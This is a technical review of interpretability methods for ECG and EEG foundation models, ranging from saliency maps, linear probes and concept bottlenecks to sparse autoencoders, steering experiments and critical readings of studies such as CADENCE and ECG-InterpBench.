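Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explainability methods can't justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient. A heat map may highlight part of an image without revealing what the model found there, and people tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead.

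Much of this objection doesn't apply to an audit before release. An auditor has weeks rather than seconds, can examine thousands of recordings and can test each suspicion with an experiment. A method that is wrong about one patient in five would be dangerous at the bedside but could still reveal a pattern across a dataset, provided its errors aren't systematic. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for medical language models, treating sparse autoencoders as auditing tools that cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

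Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models from the start. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she points out that a simplified explanation of a model must be wrong for some inputs, because otherwise it would be equivalent to the model. She also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful variables. This second argument applies better to intensive-care charts than to ECGs, whose 60,000 voltages mean little individually. Developers can put an interpretable model on top of an ECG encoder, but the encoder stays opaque. For dementia, nobody yet knows which measurements an interpretable model would need.

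Researchers are still far from fully explaining large networks. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand language models' mechanisms completely, but it now focuses more on work likely to help safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). ECG encoders are much smaller, but researchers still have to choose tools for narrower questions.

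### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂y/∂x(i), which is how fast the model's score *y* changes when one voltage *x(i)* changes slightly. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the voltage:

relevance(i) = x(i) × ∂y/∂x(i)

Multiplying the gradient by the input favours tall waves on an ECG. Suppose a detector of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) has a gradient of 1 at a point in the ST segment and 0.1 at the R peak. If the voltages there are 0.05 and 1.5 millivolts, the relevances are 0.05 and 0.15. The map highlights the R peak, although the detector is ten times as sensitive to the ST segment.

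In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained four networks on PTB-XL, each to detect one condition, and applied 13 saliency methods to them. Clinical guidelines specify where a doctor should look for each condition, so the researchers calculated what share of the relevance fell in that region. The table shows four of the methods and two baselines.

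| Method | PR interval, for a conduction delay | ST segment, for ischaemia | QRS complex, for right bundle branch block | Average correlation with voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 0.69 |
| Plain gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 0.07 |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 0.16 |
| Random relevance | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 0.00 |
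| Voltage itself | 12.2% | 35.1% | 60.7% | 1.00 |

LRP-ε passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline signal and the real one. Both did well on the block, where the correct region contains the tallest wave, but poorly on ischaemia. The SIGN version uses only the sign of each voltage, so tall waves have no advantage. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random relevance on at least one condition.

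The comparison assumes that the networks use the same parts of the ECG as the guidelines. If a network detected ischaemia from the T wave, a map that correctly showed this would score badly. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they test whether the maps are clinically plausible, not whether the maps are faithful to the model. Even so, one network's relevance in the ST segment was 4.6% or 63.8% depending on the method, so a doctor shown a single map would have little reason to trust it.

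Researchers also use sanity checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. In one check, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. In another, they train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original network's. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that some methods are insensitive to such changes. *X-Beat* (2026) reports a better result for a network that classifies pictures of ECGs. Maps from the trained network and a random one had an average correlation of −0.038, so the maps did depend on the training, though they could still be wrong about what the network uses.

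A more direct test is to hide parts of the input and measure how much the output changes. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), a study of a model that measures the pulse from video, divides the input into groups by their saliency and compares every pair. A pair counts in the map's favour if hiding the more salient group changes the prediction more, and against it otherwise. Its weight is the difference in saliency:

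F = (sum of weights in favour − sum of weights against) / sum of all weights

Suppose three groups have saliencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding them changes the estimated pulse by 5, 8 and 1 beats per minute. The saliencies rank the first two groups in the wrong order, and this pair has a weight of 0.3, the difference between their saliencies. The other two pairs are in the right order, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. F is therefore (0.7 − 0.3) / 1 = 0.4, where 1 is a perfect score.

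The result of hiding part of an ECG depends on what replaces it. If software flattens a QRS complex, the model receives what looks like a missed heartbeat, and its reaction may be poor evidence of how it handles real ECGs. Even a faithful map shows only where the important part is, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the model responded to the height of an ST segment, its slope or its length. For dementia, doctors also have no guideline on which part of the signal to examine.

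### What linear probes show

A linear probe can detect information that a saliency map can't locate, such as a patient's age. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear model to the 768 numbers in KED's representation and estimated age to within 7.7 years on average at the second hospital. The representation therefore contains information about age, but this result doesn't show that any particular prediction uses it.

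Suppose, for example, that an encoder produces two numbers, *z₁* for the make of the ECG machine and *z₂* for the width of the QRS complex, and a disease classifier calculates its score as 0 × *z₁* + 2 × *z₂*. A probe can recover the make of the machine perfectly, but changing *z₁* never changes the disease score. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the information and observe the output, or test the model where the information no longer helps. When Kim and colleagues compared people of the same age, the fine-tuned model's AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.578. This drop is much better evidence than the probe's result that the model had relied heavily on age or on changes that accompany it.

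A failed probe can also mislead, since the information may still be present. If one number in the representation rises steadily with heart rate, a linear probe on it can separate fast rates from slow ones but not abnormal rates from normal ones, because abnormal rates lie at both ends and the probe has only one threshold. A more flexible probe could separate them, but it might also learn a pattern that the clinical classifier never uses.

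### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) introduced a way to connect a probe to the model's output. For an ECG model, it would work like this:

1. Collect ECGs that show a concept, such as an inverted T wave, and a random set for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the model and record their representations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept.
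4. For each patient, calculate how the model's score *h* would change if the representation *z* moved slightly in that direction.

The last step uses the gradient of the score:

S = ∇h(z) · v

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 0.30 − 0.16, or 0.14. A positive S means that moving towards the concept raises the score. The final result is the share of patients in a diagnostic class with a positive S. Researchers repeat the procedure with other random sets to check that the result isn't due to chance.

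This method comes closer to showing what the model uses, but it has several weaknesses. The share reflects only whether each effect is positive or negative, so a large effect and a negligible one look the same. If the ECGs with inverted T waves come from older patients, the vector will point partly towards age. Small moves along it may lead to representations that no real ECG would produce. Researchers can test only the concepts they think of, so the method would be unlikely to reveal an unexpected sign of dementia.

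### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck builds the explanation into the model. One network estimates named concepts from the signal, and a second, usually simple, model makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here *x* is the ECG, *ĉ* is the list of estimated concepts and *ŷ* is the prediction. If the model estimates a QRS width of 130 milliseconds and a cardiologist measures 100, the cardiologist can correct the value and get a new diagnosis. Saliency maps and probes don't allow this kind of correction.

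The design needs labels for every concept and discards any information those concepts don't capture. It works best for diagnoses that doctors already define by measurements. A dementia model limited to the usual ECG intervals and waves might lose the faint signal that made the ECG interesting.

Concept estimates can also carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. KED's 105 interpretations could serve as a bottleneck, but on ECGs that clinicians have read as normal, the probability of infarction doesn't really describe infarction. If it rises from 1% to 2% with age, the second model can use it as a measure of age. Infarction would then appear in the explanation even though the prediction depended on age. Rounding each concept to yes or no reduces leakage but usually lowers accuracy.

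### Written explanations from ECG-reading language models

Some developers connect an ECG encoder to a language model that writes a report or explains a diagnosis. Khan and colleagues expect such combinations to become central to heart care. The text is easier to read than a saliency map, but it can be fluent and medically sensible without describing the patient's ECG.

The simplest test of whether a model uses the ECG is to remove it. *ECG-LLM* (2026) reports that its model declined to make a diagnosis without the trace and asked for it, and that random noise made its answers incoherent. In *ELF* (2026), replacing the signal with noise or zeros, or leaving it out, lowered a model's scores, but the researchers caution that this doesn't establish that the model understands ECGs. They also found that accuracy was highest when they trained only the language model and froze the layer that feeds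 in the signal, which they take as a sign that the language model accounts for most of the performance. However, a frozen layer can still pass on the signal, so the language model may have learned to read that signal.

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested each step of an explanation on more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses. A model first guessed the diagnosis. It then had to choose a relevant criterion, decide whether the ECG met it, point to the leads, waves and measurements that showed this, and decide whether it had enough evidence. ECG-R1, a model built for ECGs, got 86% of the initial diagnoses right on cases from PTB-XL but completed only 6.4% of the chains of reasoning without an error. On a smaller set of the same kind of cases, two physicians did so for 56% and 71% of the chains, and the best of three models did so for 8%.

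These rates exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a chain has about eight steps and one mistake ends it. A model that got 70% of the steps right would complete only about 6% of chains. But the models were also poor at individual steps that require looking closely at the trace. On the smaller PTB-XL set, ECG-R1 chose the correct range for a measurement 30% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the physicians. The general models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, have successors that may do better.

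Oh and colleagues then withheld the ECG or swapped it for another patient's. Initial diagnostic accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, so the three models tested had been using the ECG. But they still got 72% to 91% as far through the reasoning steps as they had with the correct ECG. Part of this is unavoidable, because choosing a criterion requires only textbook knowledge. The rest suggests that the models used the ECG for an overall impression and added much of the detail from what they knew about the disease.

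Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write code to check each claim in free-form explanations, such as "the heartbeats are irregular", against the recording. This checker confirmed every claim in 67% of cardiologists' notes, compared with 15% to 16% of explanations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25% to 30% of those from the best specialised models on some tasks. Among the failures on cardiologists' notes that physicians reviewed, 63% came from errors by the software that locates the waves. Such errors probably lower every score, but they're unlikely to explain such a large gap between the cardiologists and the models.

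In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed an infarction but justified it with deep Q waves (downward dips at the start of the QRS complex) that were not in the trace. A doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have trusted the explanation too. Across models and tasks, the accuracy of the final answer had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the reasoning matched medical criteria, but only 0.18 with how well the reasoning described the signal. Even when the description is correct, the model may have reached its answer some other way, and checking the text against the ECG can't show whether it did.

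Training can encourage models to cite better evidence. For *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model measurements from each ECG and a textbook procedure, had it write 30,000 explanations, and trained ECG-R1 on them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward ECG-R1 for including the key evidence at each step. In Oh and colleagues' tests, the reinforcement learning raised the share of completed chains only from 5.9% to 6.4% on PTB-XL, and from 5.8% to 6.1% on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

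## Decomposing ECG representations with sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept activation vectors can test an encoder only for concepts that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits a representation into thousands of parts, called features, without using labels. Researchers then try to find out what each feature means.

### Superposition

CSFM describes each 100-millisecond patch of an ECG with 768 numbers. A single number in a representation often responds to several unrelated properties of the signal, which makes the numbers hard to study one at a time. A second network would be unnecessary if each number tracked one property, such as atrial fibrillation or the width of the QRS complex.

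The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. Each colour is an arrow of length 1, with 120° between arrows, and the stored point is the sum of the arrows for the colours present. A colour's reading is how far that point lies along its arrow. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the colour exactly. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 and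 the third colour reads −1, so the right colours come out at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

Overlap therefore does little harm as long as few features are present at once. ECGs may meet this condition, since any one heartbeat shows only a few of the many possible abnormalities. Directions also tend to overlap less in 768 dimensions than in two, and a random pair typically overlaps by only about 0.04. When 8 equally strong features are active, the others disturb each reading by roughly 0.1, compared with about 0.4 when 128 are active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks but cautioned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

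### Training the dictionary

An SAE is meant to undo the overlap by learning a dictionary of directions and describing each representation as a sum of a few of them. CADENCE, which Duan and colleagues published in July 2026, does this for the six-layer version of CSFM. They ran 150,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG through the frozen encoder and kept 60 of each ECG's 1,200 tokens from the last layer, spread evenly over the 12 leads. This gave about nine million lists of 768 numbers. They deliberately included many ECGs with rare diagnoses, and set aside about 15,000 ECGs from other patients for testing.

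For each token *x*, the SAE calculates:

z = BatchTopK[ W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc ]

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the SAE's encoder. It gives each of 8,192 features a score, and BatchTopK sets all but the largest scores to zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a list of 768 numbers, and adds up the results to reconstruct the token. Training sets the weights W and the constants b.

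BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the highest-scoring features across a whole batch of tokens. Suppose it keeps an average of two features per token, and the batch has two tokens, with scores of 9, 7 and 5 for the first and 4, 2 and 1 for the second. The four largest scores are kept, so the first token has three active features and the second has one. This lets a complicated patch use more features than a flat stretch of baseline. Duan and colleagues kept an average of 128 features per token. After training, the original method replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, so that a patient's features don't depend on who else is in the batch.

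The loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.03 ‖(x − x̂) − x̂_aux‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. If all 8,192 features could be active at once, the SAE could reconstruct every token perfectly using meaningless directions. Allowing only 128 active features favours directions that recur in many tokens. The second term trains dead features, which are no longer active for any token, to reconstruct what the live features missed, written x̂_aux. This gives some dead features a chance to become useful.

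Duan and colleagues tried four dictionary sizes and four levels of sparsity. With 128 active features, enlarging the dictionary from 8,192 to 32,768 hardly improved the reconstruction, while the share of dead features rose from 21% to 70%. They chose 8,192 partly because it gave the most features that matched a single diagnosis, though only one more than 16,384 did (459 versus 458). This criterion also favors dictionaries whose features agree with the same kind of labels that the researchers later used to judge the result.

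The finished SAE explains 96.8% of the variance in the tokens and has 6,482 live features and 1,710 dead ones. Training on about ten times as many tokens raised the explained variance only to 97.0% and the share of dead features to 33%. The unexplained 3% could still matter because squared error gives most weight to large and common variations, as it does in masked reconstruction. A faint sign that affects few tokens could therefore disappear from the reconstruction and barely raise the loss.

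### Matching features to diagnoses

To find out what the features meant, Duan and colleagues compared them with 16 diagnoses in the held-out patients. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in an ECG and calculated how well that number separated patients with and without each diagnosis. They treated an AUROC of 0.1 as 0.9, because a feature that is reliably inactive in a disease is as informative as one that is reliably active. The best feature for each diagnosis had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the 768 original dimensions. For abnormal waveform measurements, such as a wide QRS complex, the averages were 0.90 and 0.83.

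The table also gives AUROCs for linear probes, which combine all the features or all the dimensions.

| Diagnosis | Best feature | Best dimension | Probe on features | Probe on dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.946 | 0.915 |
| Old or new infarction, lower wall | 0.830 | 0.642 | 0.943 | 0.896 |
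| Thickened left ventricle | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.875 | 0.853 |
| Average of 16 diagnoses | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.946 | 0.929 |

Because each token covers one patch of one lead, researchers can show where on the trace a feature is active. Feature 5530 marks premature ventricular beats, which are early, wide beats that start in the lower chambers. In the published example, it is active at the early beat and the pause after it, and inactive at the normal beats. Feature 5715 marks the wavering baseline that replaces the P waves in atrial fibrillation. Another feature is active on the long, flat stretches between the beats of a slow heart. A saliency map can highlight the same places, but it explains a single prediction, while a feature is part of the representation and can be looked up in every recording. Only one or two example ECGs are given for each feature, so they don't show how often a feature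 is active in the wrong place.

The weakest matches were for a thickened left ventricle and low QRS voltage, where the best feature reached 0.712. Doctors recognise both partly from absolute voltage, which CSFM's preprocessing removes. The probes reached about 0.87 on both, so the encoder does contain relevant information, but it is spread over many features. An auditor who searched only for a single "thick ventricle" feature would have missed most of it.

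Duan and colleagues also compared the average activations of patients with different diagnoses. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter had similar patterns, and so did conduction blocks and a wide QRS complex. They present this as physiology that the SAE recovered without being given that information. But a complete bundle branch block has a wide QRS complex by definition, so the conduction block and wide QRS groups share many patients, and some of their similarity would appear in almost any representation.

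### How much of the advantage is real

Duan and colleagues picked the best of 8,192 features and the best of 768 dimensions on the test patients, which favors the features because there are more of them to choose from. Luck alone doesn't explain the gap, because for a diagnosis as common as premature beats, the best of 8,192 meaningless features would score about 0.55 on 15,000 ECGs, compared with about 0.54 for the best of 768. The more serious possibility is that any large set of directions, even an untrained one, would include some that lie close to a diagnosis. The paper's control used pure noise, so it doesn't test for that.

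The features had a second advantage because their probe received each feature's maximum over the whole ECG, while the probe on dimensions received averages. The scores for single dimensions appear to use the same averages. A premature beat might affect only 24 of the 1,200 tokens, so averaging would reduce its signal to 2% of its peak, while taking the maximum preserves the peak.

This seems to have affected the results. The gaps between the best feature and the best dimension are among the largest for left-axis deviation (0.922 against 0.730) and infarctions, which show up in particular leads. They are smallest for atrial flutter (0.874 against 0.854) and a slow heart rate (0.984 against 0.957), which affect the whole recording. Genuinely better features could produce the same pattern, and nobody can tell which explanation is right until someone takes the maximum of the original dimensions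 too.

The paper also overstates the features' advantage in the early layers. It reports that the best feature beats the best dimension at every layer, but in the first layer its figures for the 16 diagnoses average 0.726 for features and 0.736 for dimensions.

The labels are another weakness, because they come from keywords in the same machine-written reports that CSFM learned from. A feature could score well by matching the reporting software's mistakes.

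A test on PTB-XL, where cardiologists supplied the diagnoses, partly answers this. Without retraining, the best features averaged 0.825 and the best dimensions 0.720. However, Duan and colleagues apparently chose the best features again for the new dataset. The result therefore shows that the dictionary still contains useful features at another hospital, but not that feature 5715 still indicates atrial fibrillation there. Example traces suggest that it does.

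CADENCE may be the first use of SAEs on an ECG foundation model. Duan and colleagues describe it as the first on a foundation model for physiological time series, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) had applied SAEs to three EEG models two months earlier. One of the three, SleepFM, was also trained on ECGs. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) had already put an SAE inside a transformer trained on recordings of brain cells.

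### Descriptions by a language model

Duan and colleagues had thousands of features, too many to interpret by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 mini. For each feature, they gave the model images of the ECG segments where the feature was most active, along with counts of the leads and parts of the heartbeat involved, and it wrote a short description. The model then used only this description to predict how active the feature would be in new segments. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.65 across 1,000 features, and 92% of the features had a correlation above 0.3.

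That is a good result for the features they tested, but they had first excluded features that were rare, weak, almost always active or spread over many leads. They excluded the last group because it had accounted for almost all the failed descriptions in a pilot. Only 2,991 features remained, or 46% of the live ones. The descriptions can also be too general to identify a feature. Two of the three published examples have the same name, "aVR pre-QRS notch" (aVR is one of the 12 leads).

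It is unclear whether the language model received any report text. According to the main text it did not, but the published prompt includes the report phrases most common among the feature's top ECGs and the diagnosis that the feature matched best. Adding the full reports raised the median correlation only from 0.665 to 0.670. If the phrases were already in the prompt, this small gain doesn't show how well the model would do without those phrases.

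Even an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the encoder learned anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of the language model GPT-2 with random weights, and a language model could still write high-scoring descriptions of the features. An SAE trained on an untrained copy of CSFM would be a useful control for the ECG descriptions.

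### Setting a feature to zero

CADENCE also tests how changing a feature affects a prediction. For each of four targets, the researchers trained a linear classifier on CSFM's average representation and found the feature that contributed most to the classifier's score, which is a logit (the logarithm of the odds). They then set that feature to zero in 80 ECGs that the classifier had confidently called positive and decoded the result back into CSFM's 768 numbers.

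| Target | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | −0.62 |
| Wide QRS complex | −0.40 |
| Age | −0.36 |
| Death within a year | −0.27 |

Removing a random feature of similar frequency and strength, or a feature for atrial fibrillation, left the logits unchanged. Duan and colleagues conclude that a single feature selectively controls each prediction.

Most of this result follows from the arithmetic. If the classifier has weights *w*, and a feature has direction *d* and average activation *z*, removing the feature changes the logit by:

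change = −z (w · d)

Duan and colleagues also used this contribution to pick the feature, so the logit had to fall by the amount they had already calculated. They chose the atrial fibrillation feature at right angles to the classifier's weights, which makes *w · d* zero and guarantees no effect. The random feature was a fairer control, but most pairs of directions in 768 dimensions barely overlap, so its effect would probably have been small too.

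A fall of 0.62 multiplies the odds by 0.54, which would lower a predicted probability of 95% to about 91%. The strongest feature for left bundle branch block therefore affects the prediction, but the classifier would still diagnose the block without it. The edit came after CSFM's last layer, so it could not affect the encoder's computation. The experiment therefore tests a classifier attached to CSFM and provides little evidence about how CSFM itself processes an ECG.

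### Six encoders and 450 dictionaries

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026), a later benchmark from the same laboratory, used stricter methods and got less favorable results. It covers CSFM, ECG-FM, Kim's ECG-JEPA, HuBERT-ECG, ST-MEM and CARDIAC-FM, which was also trained on MRI scans of the heart. For each encoder, Duan trained SAEs at five depths, in five sizes from 768 to 24,576 features, and with three random seeds, which set an SAE's starting weights. Across the six encoders, this produced 450 SAEs, each with an average of 96 active features. All six encoders use 768 numbers per layer, so the SAE sizes match exactly across encoders.

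The concepts were 49 waveform measurements from PTB-XL, such as heart rate and QRS duration. For each one, Duan picked the feature that correlated most strongly with it in the training ECGs, then scored that feature on 3,325 ECGs from other patients so that the selection would not inflate the score.

The benchmark also has the control that CADENCE lacked. Duan replaced the 6,144 learned directions of a mid-sized SAE with random ones 20 times, keeping the sparsity and selection the same. The table shows average absolute correlations with the 49 measurements.

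| Encoder | Best random direction | Best SAE feature | Best original dimension | All dimensions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.232 | 0.320 | 0.377 | 0.764 |
| CSFM | 0.190 | 0.266 | 0.301 | 0.651 |
| ECG-FM | 0.243 | 0.321 | 0.385 | 0.766 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.290 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.726 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.231 | 0.265 | 0.325 | 0.665 |
| ST-MEM | 0.245 | 0.311 | 0.379 | 0.725 |

The learned features beat the random directions in every encoder, by 0.034 to 0.088, so the size of the dictionary alone does not explain their matches. But the best original dimension beat the best learned feature in every encoder, even though there were only an eighth as many dimensions to choose from. For CSFM, the order was reversed in CADENCE.

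The benchmark seems to condense each ECG into a single vector before the SAE processes it, so features and dimensions would start from the same summary. CADENCE's advantage disappeared in this benchmark, as expected if pooling explains much of it.

The choice of measure also puts sparse features at a disadvantage. With 96 of 6,144 features active, the average feature is active in 1.6% of ECGs. Even if those were exactly the ECGs with the fastest heart rates, the correlation with heart rate could be no more than about 0.32, assuming heart rates follow a bell curve. The original dimensions have a value for every ECG, so this limit does not apply to them. A yes-or-no diagnosis suits a sparse feature better, so neither study settles how the two compare. A fair comparison would use cardiologists' diagnoses, pool both kinds of unit in the same way and select the best units on training patients.

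The comparison between SAE features and an ECG model's own dimensions might also need a stronger baseline, such as the neurons inside the model's layers. Both ECG studies took their dimensions from the layers' outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with SAE features.

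Sparsity also reduced accuracy. For CSFM, a linear model predicted the measurements with an average correlation of 0.536 when given all 6,144 features, compared with 0.651 when given the 768 original numbers. Across the encoders, the features retained 80% to 87% of the original correlation. Duan and colleagues had found no such loss in CADENCE, where the probe on features benefited from maximum pooling.

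SAE features did better than dimensions when Duan edited them, because the edits changed unrelated measurements less. Each edit changed five features or five dimensions, with doses set to move the target measurement by the same amount. In CSFM, editing dimensions changed unrelated measurements by 2.1 times as much as the target, compared with 0.9 times for features. Features had smaller side effects in all five encoders where enough edits worked, but only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements per encoder qualified. A side effect nearly as large as the intended one also still amounts to poor control.

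### The same encoder, a different dictionary

Duan repeated all 450 runs on 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, with seven measurements instead of 49. The table averages the results over depths and dictionary sizes. Concept exposure is the correlation of the best feature. The last two columns compare SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

| Encoder | Reconstruction | Concept exposure | Dead features | Agreement of features | Agreement of subspaces |
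|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.958 | 0.295 | 17% | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| CSFM | 0.979 | 0.261 | 38% | 0.293 | 0.778 |
| ECG-FM | 0.955 | 0.282 | 10% | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.985 | 0.324 | 45% | 0.340 | 0.748 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.990 | 0.279 | 55% | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| ST-MEM | 0.960 | 0.274 | 21% | 0.348 | 0.760 |

HuBERT-ECG is the easiest encoder to reconstruct but has the most dead features and only middling concept exposure, while ECG-JEPA exposes the measurements best. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a cardiologist will find the features meaningful. Larger dictionaries didn't improve concept exposure, which was highest, at 0.299, with just 768 features. However, those features are also active more often, which raises the maximum correlation they can reach.

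Feature agreement across seeds is low. To measure it, Duan took up to 256 of the most active features from each SAE, paired them with those from another seed to maximise total cosine similarity, and averaged the cosines. Identical features would score 1. CSFM's 0.293 corresponds to an angle of 73° between a feature and its match, and even ECG-FM's 0.378 corresponds to 68°. CSFM, which CADENCE decomposes into named features, has the lowest scores of the six encoders for both feature agreement and concept exposure.

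SAEs trained on language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2, about half of the BatchTopK features reappeared in nearly every run, and a tenth reappeared in almost none. An average like CSFM's could hide a similar mix of reliable and unreliable features, and the benchmark doesn't report which are which.

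The subspaces agree much better. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a group of directions. Suppose an encoder stores two related properties of the T wave in a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 45° and 135°. The best match between their features has a cosine of only 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs, while features that didn't share one reappeared almost every time.

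The subspace scores of 0.70 to 0.78 are less impressive than they look beside the feature scores, because their chance baseline is higher. Two random sets of 256 directions in 768 dimensions would overlap by about 0.33 on the usual measure. The agreement is still well above chance, which suggests that different SAEs capture much of the same information but divide it among their features differently.

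An auditor who reports that "feature 5715 detects atrial fibrillation" is therefore describing the result of one SAE training run. The encoder may represent atrial fibrillation reliably, but a second SAE might split that feature in two or merge it with one for flutter. Similarly, a feature that identifies the make of the ECG machine, a suspected shortcut, might have no counterpart in a second SAE.

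The remedy is to train several SAEs and count how often each feature returns. Gerasimov and colleagues call two features a match if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, and estimate a feature's stability as:

stability = number of other SAEs with a match / number of other SAEs

They also pooled the features from many runs, built a new dictionary from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. This dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's representations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Doing the same for CSFM should take little compute, because an SAE of CADENCE's size has only about 12.6 million weights. For features that don't reappear across runs, an auditor can report the subspace they share and test it as a whole, for example by removing it and checking whether a new probe can still identify the ECG machine.

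## Inspecting EEG and intensive-care models, and testing features by changing them

An auditor who has found and correctly named a stable feature for the make of the ECG machine still doesn't know whether removing it is safe, because the same direction may carry part of the model's information about infarction. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the feature and measuring the effect on its own concept and on others the model needs. CADENCE's ablation test was a weak version, because Duan and colleagues chose each feature using nearly the same quantity they then measured. Researchers have run more demanding tests on EEG models and on models of clinical records.

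### A name can reflect the size of the edit

A common way to name a feature is to remove something from the input and see which features respond. Cao, Li and Zhu (*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, 2026) tested this on the alpha band of the EEG, waves of 8 to 12 cycles a second that are strongest when a relaxed person closes their eyes. They filtered out the band and counted how often each SAE feature was active before and after. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 cycles a second. They tested 27 combinations of three encoders, three datasets and three depths.

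Removing alpha changed the features' activity more than the control did in all 27 cases, by an average factor of 7.3. One of the encoders, DINOv3, had learned from ordinary images and received the EEG as a picture, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the encoders contain alpha features.

The simpler explanation is that alpha waves are large, so removing them changed the signal three to eight times as much as removing the control band. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit in each recording until both had the same distortion:

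D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

Here *x* is the original signal and *x′* is the edited one. Distortion grows with the square of the edit's strength, so an edit with 64 times the distortion must be scaled down to an eighth of its strength to match. After matching, the average ratio fell from 7.3 to 1.42. It was 1.81 for REVE and 1.41 for CBraMod, both trained on EEGs, and 1.02 for DINOv3.

The two EEG models therefore seem somewhat more sensitive to alpha than to the control band, but one control can't show that alpha is special, because the models might respond just as strongly to other slow waves. The result also depends on how "the same size" is defined. When the researchers instead divided the original responses by the energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, which would make the control band more important. In unedited recordings, the features that responded most to alpha removal had an average absolute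 correlation of only 0.14 with alpha power, compared with 0.10 for similar features. The correlations were more often negative than positive.

### Clamping features in three EEG models

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues edited the features themselves in SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM. Their data came from 3,036 children and adults, and 917 of the recording sessions were abnormal. They first fine-tuned all three encoders to separate normal from abnormal recordings, which gave AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.95. The results therefore apply to the fine-tuned versions, in which abnormality may be unusually prominent, rather than to the original foundation models. Replacing the representations with an SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.017.

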